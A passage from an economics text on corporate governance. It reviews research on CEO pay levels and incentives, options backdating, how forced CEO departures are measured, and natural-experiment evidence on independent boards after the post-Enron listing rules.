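| Mid-sized | 0.61% | $24 million | $61,000 | $2.4 million |
| Small | 1.26% | $13 million | $126,000 | $1.3 million |

As in the theory described earlier, a chief executive's percentage stake matters for perks such as a company jet, while the stake's dollar value matters for decisions that affect the whole business. Chief executives of the largest companies hold smaller percentages that are worth more, so they have the least reason to refuse perks and the most reason to look for a better strategy. Between 1992 and 2014, the median stake at S&P 500 companies fell slightly, from 0.37% to 0.34%, while its value rose from $19 million to $67 million after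 inflation.

Jensen and Murphy had recommended paying executives more in shares and options, and in the 1990s boards did so on a huge scale. Murphy writes that he and Jensen had naively expected options to replace other pay. Instead, companies added options to pay that was already competitive, and chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies tripled in less than a decade, after adjusting for inflation.

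Murphy came to think that directors had treated options as almost free, because granting them required no cash and, at the time, no charge against profits. But options cost shareholders money, and executives valued them at less than that cost because they could not spread the risk. Edmans and colleagues cite calculations that an executive might discount typical ten-year options by 40 to 60%. A grant that cost shareholders $10 million might be worth only $4 million to $6 million to the executive. To justify the difference, it would have to improve the executive's decisions or keep them at the company.

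### What large companies pay

Among 337 S&P 500 chief executives who had led their companies for at least two years, median pay for 2025 was $17.7 million, 5.9% more than the year before (Batish, 2026, *S&P 500 CEO Compensation Growth Slows to Lowest Rate Since 2022*). The median company paid its chief executive 200 times as much as its median employee. Extreme cases, such as Tesla's award to Elon Musk, hardly affect a median.

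Chief executives receive most of their pay in shares. Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026) gives a median of $10.9 million for share awards, $2.7 million for performance bonuses, $1.3 million for salary and about $310,000 for perks. The figures don't add up to $17.7 million because each is a separate median. The median for options is zero because more than half of the companies granted none. Perks rose by 17.7%, which Batish links to spending on security after the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

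Chief executives are paid less at smaller companies. *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives median pay for the 2024 financial year as $16.5 million in the S&P 500 and $6.7 million in the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies.

These figures value shares and options when the board grants them, but the executive may eventually receive a very different amount. The Cato Institute's *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* explains that the value at grant is the better guide to the board's decisions, because the board does not control the share price afterwards.

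Edmans and colleagues report that executive pay changed little between the 1940s and the mid-1970s and then rose quickly. Median pay at S&P 500 companies rose from $3.1 million in 1992 to $10 million in 2001, in 2014 dollars, and was almost the same in 2014. Options fell from 49% of pay in 2000 to 16% in 2014, while restricted shares, which executives cannot sell until they vest, rose from 7% to 44%. Many of these shares vest only if the company meets a target, such as one for profit or share performance. The proportion of the 750 largest companies granting shares or options with such conditions rose from 20% in 1998 to 70% in 2012.

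Even very high chief executive pay is small compared with the value of a large company. In 2014 the median chief executive's pay was about 0.03% of the value of the median S&P 500 company. Shareholders therefore usually have more to lose from a chief executive's bad decisions than from high pay.

### Competition for talent

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, argue that chief executives' pay has risen because their companies have grown. A slightly better executive is worth more to a large company than to a small one, so the largest companies hire the best executives and pay the most.

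Suppose three companies are worth $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, and three executives differ in ability. At any company, replacing an executive with the next more able one would raise the company's value by 0.01%. The least able executive runs the smallest company for $5 million. That company would gain $1 million from hiring the middle executive, so the $20 billion company has to pay that executive at least $6 million. The $20 billion company would gain $2 million from hiring the best executive, so the largest company has to pay that executive at least $8 million. If all three companies doubled in value, these two minimums would rise to $7 million and $11 million, even though no executive had become more able. But if only the largest company doubled in value, it could still keep its executive for $8 million, because no other company would offer more.

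With many companies, Gabaix and Landier's main version of the model makes pay proportional to:

(value of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (value of the executive's own company)^(1/3)

The exponent of 1/3 is the cube-root link described earlier between a company's value and its chief executive's pay. If every company becomes six times as large, every chief executive's pay rises sixfold. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold.

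Gabaix and Landier chose the exponent of 1/3 to match what earlier studies had found, so the model's fit across companies is not evidence for it. The sixfold rise over time is a better test, because predicting it requires only that the two exponents add up to 1. That follows from assuming that talent has the same percentage effect on a company of any size.

Tiny differences in talent could explain large differences in chief executives' pay. Gabaix and Landier calculate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. At a company worth $100 billion, 0.016% is $16 million, so paying millions more for the better executive could make sense. But it is hard to believe directors can judge candidates that precisely.

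Later data also support a link between pay and company size. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

The model fits earlier decades less well, because companies grew between the 1940s and the early 1970s while pay hardly changed. Gabaix and Landier suggest that the supply of able managers may have grown too, or that companies then promoted from within and did not compete for executives. Most new chief executives still come from inside the company, and Edmans and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 3% of new chief executives at S&P 500 companies moved directly from the same job at another company. An executive may still get a raise by threatening to leave, but executives move between companies much less freely than the model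 assumes.

### Influence over the board

Bebchuk and Fried argue that directors, who set the chief executive's pay, may want to please an executive who can help them keep their seats, and that they bear little of the cost of overpaying. In this view, the main limit on pay is outrage among shareholders and the public, so executives and friendly directors prefer forms of pay that outsiders will not notice or cannot easily value. The theory predicts higher pay, and a weaker link between pay and performance, where the executive has more power over the board.

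Several patterns fit this prediction. Edmans and colleagues report that pay tends to be higher when the chief executive also chairs the board, when the executive appointed more of the outside directors, and when those directors sit on many other boards. Boards often justify pay by comparing it with pay at a group of similar companies. Almost none set target pay below the middle of the group, more than 30% set it above, and some choose highly paid executives for the comparison.

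Boards have also rewarded executives for completing takeovers, whether or not shareholders benefited. Chase Manhattan's chief executive, William Harrison, received a $20 million bonus in 2000 for negotiating the purchase of J.P. Morgan. The negotiations took three weeks, and Chase's share price later fell by a third.

Hidden pay is harder to explain as the result of open competition for talent. Before 2006, American companies disclosed little about perks. Once disclosure became compulsory, companies that had not reported any perks cut them by 34%. Edmans and colleagues suggest that a board may keep pay secret to avoid criticism from politicians or the press, even if the pay is good value for shareholders. This does not explain why companies cut perks so much once shareholders could see them.

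The link between weak boards and high pay has other possible explanations. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, an able executive can bargain for both high pay and a friendly board, so the friendly board need not be the cause of the pay. *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) simulates a company whose chief executives cannot influence their own pay. When employees had short-term incentives, the chief executives who planned furthest ahead produced the worst performance and the widest pay gap. High pay and poor performance can therefore occur together without managerial power, so the pattern alone does not prove it, although real companies may not work the way the simulated one did.

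Gabaix and Landier object that if managerial power explained the whole rise in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would in effect be stealing about 80% of their pay, which they find implausible. But their own model suggests that weak boards at a few companies can raise pay even at companies with effective boards. If a few badly run companies overpay, well-run companies have to pay more to keep their executives.

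Competition for talent explains the general rise in pay since 1980 better than managerial power does, but managerial power better explains hidden perks and rewards for bad takeovers. Neither theory fully explains why larger companies pay more. Competition for talent could produce that pattern, but an executive with power over the board could also take more from a larger company.

### Pay for luck

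If boards pay executives for their own contribution, they should usually try to filter out luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000), in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, tested whether boards do this. One test used the oil price, which affects oil companies' results but which no single executive controls. They estimated how much of each change in a company's performance came from the oil price, and found that pay followed that part about as closely as it followed changes in performance generally. They also found that pay responded to luck from exchange rates and industry-wide conditions.

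Pay for luck benefits an executive on average only if good luck raises pay more than bad luck lowers it. If luck is equally likely to add $2 million or subtract $2 million, the average effect is zero and the executive bears extra risk. But if the board absorbs half of any loss, the executive gains $2 million or loses $1 million, an average gain of $500,000. Edmans and colleagues report some evidence of this imbalance, including a 2006 study by Garvey and Milbourn in which pay responded more to good industry conditions than to bad ones.

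Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that pay followed luck more closely at companies without an outside shareholder owning at least 5%. A shareholder with $500 million in a $10 billion company has much more reason to question an undeserved bonus than one with $5,000. Well-governed companies also charged executives more for their stock options. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managerial power better explained pay at badly governed companies, while efficient contracts better explained it at well-governed ones.

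Holmström defends pay for luck on the grounds that executives should respond to changes such as a higher oil price. That argument applies whether or not a company has a large shareholder, so the difference between the two groups suggests that some boards were not paying attention. But companies with a large shareholder may differ in other ways. Private equity firms own large stakes and usually supervise managers closely, yet the companies they control compare performance with rivals no more often than other companies do, so some pay for luck may be deliberate.

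### Backdated options

David Yermack found in 1997 that share prices tended to rise just after companies granted options to their executives. He concluded that companies were granting options shortly before releasing good news. Erik Lie noticed in 2005 that the whole stock market also tended to rise after the reported grant dates. Directors may know that their own company has good news coming, but they can't predict the market that well. Companies were more likely choosing the dates afterwards, when they knew which day had the lowest price.

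Suppose a board grants options on 100,000 shares when the price is $50, but the documents give a date three weeks earlier, when it was $40. The executive can buy shares worth $50 for $40 each, an immediate gain of $1 million. The company reports that it granted the options at the market price, so under the accounting rules of the time it records no cost. Edmans and colleagues describe this as both accounting fraud and tax evasion.

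The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to report option grants within two days, which left little time to choose a favourable date. Randall Heron and Lie found in 2007 that the unusual price movements around grants became much weaker after this change, which supported Lie's explanation. They later estimated that about 30% of companies had backdated options between 1996 and 2005.

Falsely dated grants are strong evidence of board failure, because a board that needed to pay more to keep a good executive could have done so openly. Either the directors knew about the false dates or they failed to check them. Favourably timed grants were more common at companies where independent directors were a minority and where the chief executive had served for a long time. But independent directors received favourably timed grants too, so independence from management did not always make them good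 monitors.

Backdating explains little of the overall level of chief executive pay. After companies had to start reporting option grants promptly, median chief executive pay at S&P 500 companies stayed between about $8 million and $10 million for the next decade.

### Whether larger stakes make companies more valuable

If owning shares makes managers act more like owners, companies whose managers own more shares should be worth more, other things being equal. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny tested this in 1988 using Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A company with a market value of $15 billion and assets that would cost $10 billion to replace has a Q of 1.5.

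"Management Ownership and Market Valuation" (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) compared board shareholdings with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, at 371 large American companies in 1980. Q rose with the board's combined stake up to about 5%, fell between about 5% and 25%, and then rose slightly. The paper suggested that a small stake improves managers' incentives, while a larger one also makes them harder to remove. Later studies have not consistently found the same pattern.

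Charles Himmelberg, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia argued in 1999 that the relationship between managers' shareholdings and company performance might not be causal. A company may give its managers larger stakes because its business is hard to monitor, and that same feature may affect its value. They compared each company with itself over several years, which removes the effect of any feature that stays the same, and found no reliable evidence that changes in managers' stakes affected performance. However, stakes usually change slowly, so this method leaves little variation to study and could miss a real effect.

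As with board size, comparing companies can suggest the opposite of the true effect. In the linear contract example described earlier, the company with the better measure of performance gave its executive twice the share that the company with the noisy measure did, and had twice the surplus. But if the company with the noisy measure doubled its executive's share to 2/3, the extra risk would outweigh the benefit of the extra effort, and its surplus would fall from 1/6 to zero.

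The same problem makes it hard to judge how well boards set pay in general. If every board chose the best stake for its executives, a small change in any stake would make almost no difference to the company's value. Any pattern linking stakes to value across companies would then come from differences in their businesses and executives. Causation can also run from value to stake, because a rising share price makes options behave more like shares and so increases an executive's effective stake.

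Some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of share ownership on company value by looking only at differences in shareholdings associated with the chief executive's age. But Edmans and colleagues point out that a company in trouble may keep an old chief executive for longer, so age can be related to low value for reasons unrelated to shareholdings.

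## Company records on dismissals and board independence

Companies do not have to give the real reason when a chief executive leaves, and the board and the executive usually prefer to call a dismissal a "retirement". Estimates of the share of chief executives that American boards force out each year therefore range from about 1% to several times that.

### Forced or voluntary

Most researchers sort departures with a method that Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, set it out in three steps:

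1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the board fired or ousted the executive, or that the executive left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. Any other departure before the age of 60 is also forced, unless the company gives death, ill health or another job as the reason, or announces a retirement at least six months ahead.
3. A departure that counts as forced under step 2 becomes voluntary if the press convincingly explains it by reasons unrelated to the company, or if the executive stays on as chairman.

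The method relies heavily on age. If two executives leave abruptly after a bad year and their companies issue identical press releases, the method counts the departure as a dismissal if the executive is 59 and as a retirement if the executive is 60.

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, show how much the definition matters. They followed American companies outside finance and utilities from 1991 to 2007, covering 60,816 company-years. The S&P 1500 in the table is an index of large, medium and small companies that get more press coverage than most.

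| What counts as a departure | Companies | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of chief executive, except through death, illness, a takeover or an immediate executive job elsewhere | All | 11.16% |
| The company paid the executive severance or a consulting fee | S&P 1500 | 4.81% |
| The press reported that the executive was forced out | S&P 1500 | 1.54% |
| The press reported that the executive was forced out | All | 0.97% |

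Among S&P 1500 companies, payments to a departing executive were three times as common as press reports of a dismissal. Fee and colleagues take this as evidence that many "voluntary" departures were forced. Only 5.46% of executives who left before 60 later became one of the top four executives at another listed company, and the typical new job paid an estimated 24% less. Executives whom the press had not described as fired did no better than those it had.

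Fee and colleagues would treat a departure as involuntary unless there is strong evidence against it. That may go too far, since some wealthy executives do not want another job at 58, and a board may pay severance to someone who was happy to leave. But a count that relies on newspapers clearly misses many dismissals.

The same caution applies to current figures. The data firm exechange gives each departure a "Push-out Score" and treats a score of 8 or more as forced. Its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* reports that forced departures reached a record in 2024 and came close to it in 2025. Their share of all departures was lowest in 2017, at 18.7%, and was about 33% over the whole period from 2017 to 2025. Academic studies of earlier decades typically put the share between 13% and 21%. The higher share may mean that boards have become tougher, but exechange also defines forced departures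 differently.

### Departures that good results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen avoid the sorting problem by asking how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, which they call performance-induced departures. Their data cover 2,727 departures at American companies between 1993 and 2011, and they measure performance by three years of share returns compared with the industry.

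In the best-performing tenth of cases, 7.7% of chief executives leave each year. Jenter and Lewellen assume that none of these departures has anything to do with bad results and that the same 7.7% would leave at any company. In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% leave. The difference is 11 percentage points, but some executives who would have retired anyway would also have lost their jobs over the results, so the rate of performance-induced departures is slightly higher:

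(18.7% − 7.7%) / (1 − 7.7%) ≈ 12%

Performance-induced departures average 4.4% a year across all levels of performance, or 38% of all departures. This estimate is probably too low, because some executives in the top tenth who left might have stayed if results had been better. A second method, which estimates how quickly performance-induced departures decline as results improve, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. Parrino's method gives only 2.8% a year in nearly the same data.

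Most of the gap comes from departures that Parrino's method classes as voluntary. If they really were voluntary, they should be about equally common at companies that perform well and companies that perform badly, but their rate doubles from 6.8% a year at the very best performers to 13.7% at the very worst.

A performance-induced departure is not always a dismissal, since a chief executive may quit after three bad years without any push from the board. A board may also fire a successful executive for other reasons, such as an affair. Whether an underperforming executive quit or was fired may matter little to shareholders, who get a new chief executive either way, but it matters for judging boards. Because some of these executives may have quit voluntarily, the true rate of dismissal for poor results could be somewhat below Jenter and Lewellen's figures.

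Their method also gives less evidence that executives become entrenched over time. The rate of performance-induced departure falls only from 7.0% in an executive's second year to 5.3% after the sixteenth, while the rate of forced departure by Parrino's method falls from 4.6% to 1.0%. Long-serving executives tend to be over 60, so Parrino's method counts most of their dismissals as retirements.

Scandals make boards less patient with chief executives. Jenter and Lewellen studied 412 chief executives whose companies had been involved in misconduct, such as false accounts or backdated options. Afterwards, the estimated rate of performance-induced departure rose from 6.2% to 16.5% a year. Departures did not increase significantly at companies with very good results, so boards seem willing to forgive misconduct by an executive who earns shareholders high enough returns.

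The chief executive's job has also become less secure. Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, tracked the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by sales, and counted all departures, including those through takeovers and bankruptcies. On average, 12.7% of chief executives left each year from 1992 to 1997, and 16.5% from 1998 to 2005. These rates imply that average tenure fell from about eight years to six. Departures that didn't involve a takeover or bankruptcy rose from 10.3% to 12.8% a year, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The annual figures vary widely, from 25% in 2000 to 6.4% in 2003, so the comparison depends partly on where the second period starts and ends.

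Chief executive departures also became more sensitive to company performance. From 1998 to 2005, a company whose shares did 38 percentage points worse than its industry (one standard deviation) was 3.5 percentage points more likely to change its chief executive that year. Jensen and Murphy now seem to have gone too far in concluding from earlier data that the threat of dismissal gave executives little incentive, though even the worst performers usually keep their jobs for another year.

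### Blame for a bad industry

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures of chief executives at 3,042 companies from 1993 to 2009. They found that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure. A fall in the whole stock market had a smaller effect. If boards judged only ability, they would compare an executive with rivals and ignore an industry-wide slump.

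Executives who trailed their rivals tended to keep their jobs when their industry did well and lose them when it did badly. Industry conditions made little difference to executives who were beating their rivals.

Boards may be blaming executives for bad luck, much as some boards pay them for good luck. Jenter and Kanaan give two other explanations. In an industry with only a few companies, an executive's decisions may affect rivals' results too, so the slump may be partly the executive's doing. A downturn may also require different skills, such as cutting costs instead of expanding, or expose weaknesses that a boom had hidden. Kaplan and Minton found a similar pattern and prefer an explanation like the second. They suggest that boards now replace the managers of companies in declining industries, as raiders did through hostile takeovers in the 1980s.

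Fee and colleagues doubt the earlier finding that chief executives are more likely to be dismissed when their industry does badly. In their data, chief executives in the worst-performing fifth of companies relative to their industries were almost twice as likely to leave as those in the best fifth. The industry's own performance made almost no difference. They suspect two flaws in the earlier work. Journalists may be quicker to call a departure forced when a company's shares have collapsed, whatever caused the collapse. And ordinary percentage returns give a lot of weight to a few extreme years. An industry whose shares quadruple has three times the percentage return of one whose shares double, but only twice the return on the logarithmic scale that Fee and colleagues prefer.

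Kaplan and Minton did not separate forced from voluntary departures, so how the press labelled departures can't explain their result. But their sample is much smaller and contains only very large companies. It is therefore well established that boards replace executives who fall behind their rivals, but not that boards commonly punish executives for their industry's poor performance.

### What a dismissal seems to cost

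Even if boards judge ability correctly, they may wait too long to act. A low dismissal rate does not prove that they do, because most chief executives may be good enough to keep. In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) built a model of the board's decision and fitted it to company records to estimate what the rate should be.

In the model, a company hires a chief executive of unknown ability. Each year the board sees the company's profits relative to its industry, along with other evidence such as market share and how the executive spends their time. It revises its estimate of the executive's ability and then decides whether a replacement, whose ability is also unknown, would be worth the cost.

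A simplified example shows how the cost affects the decision. Suppose an executive's ability is the profit they add each year compared with an average successor. Suppose also that profits are noisy enough that, after t years, the board's best estimate of how far the executive falls short of that successor each year is the total profit shortfall divided by t + 4. The company misses its expected profit by $200 million every year, and the executive would stay for another seven years if not dismissed.

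| Years of poor results | Estimated harm per year | Expected gain from replacing the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $280 million |
| 2 | $67 million | $467 million |
| 3 | $86 million | $600 million |

If replacing the executive costs $300 million, the board should keep the executive after one bad year and replace them after a second. A board that behaves as if the cost were $1.3 billion would need to see more than fifty such years before replacing the executive.

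Taylor used newspaper reports to classify chief executives' departures from large companies from 1970 to 2006 and found that boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year. He then used the model to estimate how much boards must think a dismissal costs, given that they dismissed so few. He estimated at least $200 million, and in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton he put the average at about $1.3 billion.

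Shareholders bear part of the cost of dismissing a chief executive, including severance, search fees and the disruption when a successor replaces other managers and changes the strategy. These costs reduce profits, so profit records can help measure them. Taylor estimates them at about $300 million. The other $1 billion does not show up in profits. Taylor attributes it to entrenchment, meaning anything that makes directors reluctant to dismiss an executive but costs shareholders nothing, such as stress, friendship with the executive or indifference to shareholders.

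The model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and companies would be worth 3% more. Profitability would improve much less, because a bad executive does some damage before the board finds out and companies would pay the real cost of replacement more often.

The entrenchment figure is what remains after the model accounts for everything else, so it includes any error in the model. The most obvious weakness is the 2% dismissal rate. According to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011), Taylor thinks his definition probably misses some dismissals. If the true rate is nearer to Jenter and Lewellen's 4.4% or 6.4%, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than the model implies, and the cost needed to explain their behaviour is smaller.

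The model also assumes that an executive's ability never changes. If so, a bad year long ago would count as much as a bad year now, as it does in the example, and each new result would matter less as the board grew surer of its opinion. Jenter and Lewellen find instead that results from three years ago have about a third of the influence of last year's, and earlier results have almost none. New results matter about as much in an executive's tenth year as in the second. Boards behave as if an executive who suited the company a few years ago may not suit it now, which is plausible for a business facing new technology or competitors. It is unclear whether allowing for this would raise or lower Taylor's estimate of entrenchment.

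Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, uses another model to estimate that switching chief executives costs 20% of the median company's annual earnings. Most of the harm comes from companies keeping badly matched executives because switching is expensive, and it lowers the median company's value by 4.8%. In both models, costly replacement keeps the wrong executives in the job, but the size of the cost clearly depends on how the researcher sets up the problem.

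Taylor's average combines companies with very different levels of entrenchment. He found almost none among the larger half of the S&P 500, and he suggests this is because directors of the best-known companies care more about their public reputations. He also found less entrenchment after 1990 than before. The case that boards are too slow to dismiss chief executives is therefore strongest for smaller companies and earlier decades.

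Making dismissal easier would not necessarily benefit shareholders. As Taylor points out, they may accept a friendly board to attract a talented executive, and the model does not include that choice. Executives who expected a one in eight chance of dismissal each year would want more pay or take fewer risks. Shareholders can also be wrong about whom to fire. Fisman et al. (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, find evidence that protecting directors from shareholder pressure can improve their decisions about dismissal.

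### Independent of whom?

Directors who work for the chief executive have a reason not to vote for a dismissal. Michael Weisbach tested in 1988 whether outside directors behave differently, using records from 367 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 1974 and 1983. He compared boards on which at least 60% of directors were outsiders with boards on which no more than 40% were. Poor share returns and falling profits were more likely to lead to the chief executive's resignation at companies with mostly outside directors. The difference remained after he controlled for company size, industry and share ownership.

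In Weisbach's study and others from that period, the worst-performing tenth of companies were only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely than the best-performing tenth to force out their chief executive in a given year.

Masulis (2020), in *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives*, explains that companies in trouble often add independent directors, sometimes because lenders insist on it after the company breaks the terms of a loan. Companies that do well tend to add directors with closer ties to management, as the bargaining model of boards predicts. Independent boards can therefore be associated with poor results even if they improve them, so comparing companies' earnings can mislead. Weisbach's approach of studying one decision, dismissal, reduces this problem but does not remove it. A company run by its founder's family, for example, may have few outside directors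 and also be unwilling to replace the founder's daughter as chief executive, whoever sits on the board.

An outside director may still owe the seat to the chief executive. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen call a director co-opted if the director joined the board after the chief executive took office, since the executive probably had some say in the appointment. Suppose nine of a board's ten directors are formally independent, but seven of those nine joined under the current chief executive. The board is 90% independent by the usual measure, which is based only on jobs and business ties. Coles and colleagues prefer to count only the independent directors who were there before the chief executive, which makes the board 20% independent.

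"Co-opted Boards" (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that a chief executive's departure depended less on company results when more of the board was co-opted, meaning appointed after the executive took office. Pay was also higher at these companies, but it was not more closely tied to performance. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed before the executive was a better predictor of how closely a board monitored than the share who were independent.

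This is good evidence that the formal label of independence misses something, but loyalty is not the only possible reason. Co-option rises with an executive's time in office, as earlier directors retire, and executives who stay for many years have usually done well. A board that has watched someone succeed for ten years may reasonably forgive a bad year. Directors who joined under the executive may also have joined because they liked the strategy, and may defend it out of conviction. Studies that use Parrino's method may also make heavily co-opted boards look more lenient than they are, because the executives are often over 60 and the method may count their dismissals as retirements.

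## Natural experiments with board rules, directors and option grants

Companies choose their own boards, so researchers cannot tell from company records alone whether independent directors make a difference. A natural experiment uses a change that companies did not choose and that affects only some of them. Researchers compare how the affected companies and the others behave before and after the change.

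Suppose a new rule forces some companies to appoint more independent directors. They dismissed 2% of their chief executives a year before the rule and 3% afterwards. The rise might have nothing to do with the rule, because something else may have changed how all boards behave. But if companies that already complied went from 4% to 3.5% over the same years, the estimated effect of the rule is:

(3% − 2%) − (3.5% − 4%) = 1.5 percentage points

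Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the rule. Parallel trends make the assumption more believable but do not prove it.

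### The rules that followed Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. WorldCom, a telephone company, followed in July 2002 after overstating its profits by billions of dollars. Directors of both companies later paid investors partly with their own money.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules that regulators approved in late 2003 also required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for nominating directors and setting executives' pay. Companies had to comply during 2004 or 2005, depending on how they elected their directors. Those with a controlling shareholder were exempt from most of these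 rules.

Many companies already complied with the rules on outside directors, so researchers can compare them with companies that had to change their boards. Most of Enron's directors had been outsiders, which gave reason to doubt from the start that the rules would make boards more vigilant.

### Dismissals under the new rules

Guo and Masulis (2013) used these rules in *Board Structure and Monitoring* to test whether independence makes boards quicker to dismiss an executive after poor results. They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. At the end of 2001, 25% of the companies lacked a majority of independent directors, and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee.

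The table shows how much the annual chance of a forced departure rises when a company's results fall from the 75th percentile to the 25th. For share returns, that is a fall from 23% above the market to 20% below it.

| What the company lacked in 2001 | Measure of results | Rise in the chance of dismissal before the rules | Amount the rules added, relative to companies that already complied |
|---|---|---|---|
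| Majority of independent directors | Share returns | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Majority of independent directors | Profits | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Share returns | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Profits | 0.65 points | 2.1 points |

In every row, the rules more than doubled the effect of poor results. The nominating committee probably matters because it decides which directors keep their seats. A director has less to fear from criticising a chief executive who has no say in that decision. Consistent with this, the effect was larger at companies where the chief executive had been on the committee.

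Companies that had to make their audit or pay committees independent showed no significant change in dismissals. This helps rule out the explanation that the scandals made badly governed companies stricter, because these companies should then have become stricter too.

But companies had not ended up in the two groups at random. Those without independent boards were smaller, faster-growing and had more volatile shares, so the 2008 financial crisis may have affected them differently. Guo and Masulis matched them with similar companies in the same industry, but only on features they could measure. For the board rule, they could not match on the proportion of independent directors, because that proportion determined which group a company was in. The nominating committee result is more convincing, because it also held among companies whose boards already had an independent majority.

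Dismissals are also rare. The sample had 442 forced departures, about 2% of chief executives a year. At that rate, the roughly 300 companies without independent boards would have had only about 30 dismissals in the five years after the rules took effect. Guo and Masulis left out dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, which had become more common at these companies, so their estimate omits some dismissals that stricter boards may have caused.

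Replacing executives more readily does not necessarily benefit shareholders. Guo and Masulis cite a 2013 study by Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Masulis that used a different source of variation, the number of qualified directors living near a company's headquarters. It found that independent boards responded more to poor results and that their companies performed better. However, it excluded the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from anywhere.

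Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, found that chief executives who had to accept more independent boards surrounded themselves with allies. More of their top managers were people they had hired, promoted or worked with at a previous employer. A board with few insiders depends on these managers for information about the chief executive, so the rules may have reduced the information directors received even as they made directors freer to act.

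### A pay cut that came from two companies

If powerful executives overpay themselves, a more independent board should pay them less. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2006), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, tested this with the same listing rules. Their early draft reported that pay fell 20% to 25% at companies that had to change their boards, relative to companies that already complied, mostly because of smaller option grants. The version published in 2009 put the fall at about 17%.

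Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the effect. One was Apple, where Steve Jobs's pay dropped from $600 million in 2000, almost all of it options, to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. The other was Fossil, a watch company whose chief executive, Kosta Kartsotis, asked for his pay to be cut from $255,000 to nearly zero.

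Neither case involved independent directors restraining a greedy executive. As Guthrie and colleagues explain, Jobs's options were ultimately worthless, but his Apple shares gained $465 million between 2003 and 2005. Kartsotis and his brother, Fossil's founder and chairman, owned about 30% of the company. Without Apple and Fossil, the estimated fall in pay shrinks from 17% to about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

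Two companies can matter this much because economists usually study pay on a logarithmic scale, where every halving is the same size of change. On that scale, a fall from $600 million to $1 is as large as about 29 halvings. If pay fell that much at one company in a group of 100 and stayed the same at the other 99, the group's pay would appear to have fallen by about 18%. The logarithmic scale normally makes results more reliable because it stops a few enormous pay packages from dominating the average, but here it gave a huge weight to two executives who were paid almost nothing.

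The dismissal result is less vulnerable to this problem because an executive is either dismissed or not, so no single company can count for much more than another, and because Guo and Masulis capped extreme values of performance. But with only a few dozen relevant dismissals, a handful of unusual cases could still change the estimate noticeably.

Guthrie and colleagues also found that pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees independent, especially where large shareholders were well placed to supervise the board. This increase is hard to explain if independence mainly restrains greedy executives, but it fits Hermalin's argument that executives want more pay when closer monitoring makes their jobs less secure. However, Guo and Masulis's study found that committee independence did not make dismissals more sensitive to company results, so the rise in pay may have another cause.

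### When outside directors improve performance

Outside directors' lack of inside knowledge probably matters more in some businesses than in others. A director can learn a lot about a supermarket chain from its accounts and a few store visits, but a company whose value depends on an unfinished drug is much harder for an outsider to judge.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened it when information was hard to acquire. In a 2007 draft covering 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, Duchin and colleagues treated information as hard to acquire if few stock analysts followed the company, if the analysts disagreed, or if their profit forecasts were inaccurate.

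In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of outside directors raised the return on assets by 1.6 percentage points where information was easy to obtain and lowered it by 2.2 points where information was hard to obtain. The average effect across all companies was close to zero. Earlier studies may have found little effect because they averaged companies that gained with companies that lost.

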